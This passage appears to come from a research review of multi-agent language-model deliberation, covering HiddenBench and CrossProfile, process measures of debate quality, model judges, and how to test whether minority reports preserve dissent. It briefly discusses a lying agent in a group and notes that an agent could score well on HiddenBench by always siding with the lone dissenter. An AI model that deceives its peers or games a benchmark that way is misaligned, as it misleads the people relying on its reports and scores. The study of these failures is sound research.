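A better rule would account for what the other sources could have known. Two honest scouts who have seen the same route as the liar can give evidence against the liar's report by contradicting it. In the evacuation, only agent 2 knows about the dam, so the others' silence is not evidence against agent 2's report. The rule fails when only a liar can see something, because the listener then has only the liar's past record to go on.

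Anthropic points out that human institutions make similar distinctions. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that better judgment can reduce both errors even though a uniform change in trust can't.

This also exposes a weakness of HiddenBench, in which the private facts always lead to the right answer. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time when given only the private facts, and 6% when given only the shared ones. An agent that always sided with the one member who disagreed with the rest would do very well on the benchmark without weighing any facts.

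Their own benchmark, CrossProfile, fixes this by changing which agents know each fact while keeping the wording of the facts the same. It has 60 scenarios with eight versions each, and in some versions the private facts favour a wrong option. Qwen chose the right answer in 64.0% of cases with notes that kept the rarest facts, and in 64.5% with notes that kept facts at random. Accuracy with the rarest-fact notes fell to 18–40% when every agent knew the useful facts and only one agent knew each misleading fact.

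### Scoring the discussion itself

These tests need a known right answer, which many policy questions lack. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, therefore measure how a discussion unfolds. They use four process measures:

- **Engagement** is how much the agents change their positions, giving more weight to changes with good reasons.
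- **Responsiveness** is how often an agent's change moves it closer to the rest of the group.
- **Influence asymmetry** is how far one agent accounts for the changes in the others.
- **Balance** is high if the group converges gradually, and low if it collapses into agreement in one round or swings back and forth.

For multiple-choice questions, engagement among $A$ agents over $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\mathbf{1}\big[y_a^t \neq y_a^{t-1}\big].$$

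The last term is 1 if agent $a$ changed its answer $y_a$ in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $q_a^t$ is a score between 0 and 1 that a judge model gives to the agent's reasoning. Influence asymmetry uses entropy:

$$\text{Asymmetry} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log A}$$

Here $p$ lists each agent's share of the total influence. The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it.

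To check that each measure detects the right fault, Pitre and colleagues prompted agents to misbehave in specific ways. When one agent dominated, the asymmetry score worsened by 83% and the other three scores by 26–34%. When agents settled on one view too early, the balance score fell by 76%, more than any other score.

The average of the process measures also correlated with correctness. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the rank correlation was 0.52 to 0.57, depending on the models, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for whether the agents reached consensus. When the first majority was wrong, groups with high process scores recovered the right answer in 74% of cases, and groups with low scores in 40%. Part of this link comes from how engagement is measured, because a group can't recover unless some agents change their answers, and changing answers raises engagement.

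The measures are most useful for distinguishing debates that have the same outcome. A right answer may come from a real exchange of reasons, from one agent dictating to the rest, or from luck, and accuracy is the same in all three cases. A measure of agreement can even be misleading. On political questions, groups that mixed different models converged more gradually than groups running one model (0.20 against 0.12 on balance), but they ended in a less stable position (0.78 against 0.94).

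However, a group can score lower on these measures for listening to a lone dissenter. Suppose agents 1 and 2 favour treatment A, and agent 3 favours B because it alone noticed the allergy. The discussion has three rounds, agents change their positions only in the second, and the judge gives full marks for reasoning. The table compares the results when agents 1 and 2 switch to B because of the allergy and when agent 3 gives in and switches to A.

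| | Agents 1 and 2 switch to B | Agent 3 switches to A |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Changes that count as responsive | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Influence asymmetry (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Balance | 0 | 0 |

Engagement is the only measure on which the group that used the warning scores better. The switches to B don't count as responsive because B had no more support among an agent's peers than A did. Agent 3 gets the worst possible asymmetry score because it persuaded everyone. Balance is zero whether or not the group used the warning, because the group converged in a single round.

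Pitre and colleagues recognize that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer. They designed the measures for discussions in which every participant has something distinct to contribute and should have an equal say. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the measures a poor fit when one agent holds the decisive fact.

### Models as judges of open-ended decisions

Many studies instead ask a language model which discussion or decision is better. Pitre and colleagues compared such judgments with the choices of people who read pairs of debates about city planning or politics and picked the one with the better deliberation. The model judge agreed with people on 56–63% of the pairs, where chance is 50%, while the average of the process measures agreed on 70–75%.

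With at most 60 pairs per topic, each of these figures could be off by about 12 percentage points, but the process measures did better in all eight comparisons. However, they had an advantage because people were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which the measures calculate. The measures also aren't independent of model judges, since a model scores the reasoning.

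*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found a similarly weak match. It collected 4,500 human assessments of summaries of public opinion and asked language models to make the same assessments. No general-purpose model's scores correlated above 0.4 with the human scores on any quality, and the best model averaged only about 0.20. A small model trained on human assessments reached 0.48. Some of the mismatch is noise, because only one person made each assessment.

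A model judge's preference is therefore weak evidence that one open-ended decision is better than another, especially when the scores are close. Model judges are probably more reliable on narrow questions, such as whether a report mentions the dam. Planting a known fact in a discussion turns part of an open-ended evaluation into a narrow question like this.

### What a test of a minority report would need

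The same approach could show whether a minority report is faithful. The test would start with a known dissent, then check whether the report preserves it and whether readers use it.

To study a known dissent, researchers could use the agent that noticed the allergy, after confirming that it mentions the allergy and loses the vote. They could question it privately before and after the discussion to see whether it gave in. The setup can strongly affect the result. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't.

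The second check should confirm that the report states the allergy, the conclusion the agent drew from it, and whether the agent still held that conclusion at the end. Comparing the report's overall meaning with the discussion's isn't enough. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* notes that a summary can suppress minority views and still be similar in meaning to its source.

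Comparing the report with each participant's own statement is more sensitive. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used this method to find the gap between minority and other views, which reached 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for opinions on tariffs. When the researchers divided people at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's small size doesn't explain the gap.

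To test whether readers use the dissent, the researchers could give some of them the full report and others a version without the minority section, then compare their decisions. The dissenter should be wrong in about half the cases. If the dissenter were always right, a reader could get a perfect score by always siding with the minority, as on HiddenBench.

Each stage needs its own measurement because losses compound across stages and the final accuracy doesn't show which stage to fix. Suppose the agent mentions the allergy in 80% of runs, the report includes it in 70% of those, and the reader acts on it in half of the runs where the report includes it. The warning then changes the decision in only 28% of all runs.

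No published study appears to have run all three checks on a minority report. Prakash measured only whether the report had a minority section. Wan and colleagues tracked known facts, but only through the discussion.

Imel and colleagues come closest. They scripted the agents to state every fact, then had a model summarize the discussion for a reader who couldn't see it. They told the model to keep every piece of evidence, any uncertainty and any disagreement, using at most 60% of the length of the original facts. A separate copy of the model then made the decision. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B was right 51.3% of the time with the summary and about 70% with the full list of facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 59.0% and about 62%.

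This test has known facts and a reader, but it doesn't measure which facts remained in the written summaries. The readers were also small models, and the test tracks pieces of evidence rather than the position of an agent that lost a vote.

Experiments with people have studied help given during a discussion rather than a report written afterwards. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three people worked on a hidden-profile hiring task, some with a language model that could summarize the discussion as it went on. Imel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model acting as facilitator led people to share more information but didn't improve their decisions. Sharing a fact, or including it in a report, therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

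Naming the agents who stated a fact can also change how much weight a model gives it. Imel and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash complete notes on tasks in which the useful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared. The model was right 72.8% of the time when the notes listed which agents had stated each fact, and 97.2% of the time when they didn't. With the names, it gave extra weight to facts that many agents stated, although those agents had all received the same information. But removing the names lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points when the shared facts were the useful ones.

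A minority report that attributes the information about the allergy to "one agent out of three" could have the same effect on its readers. It should also include whether the other two agents considered and rejected that information or never had it.
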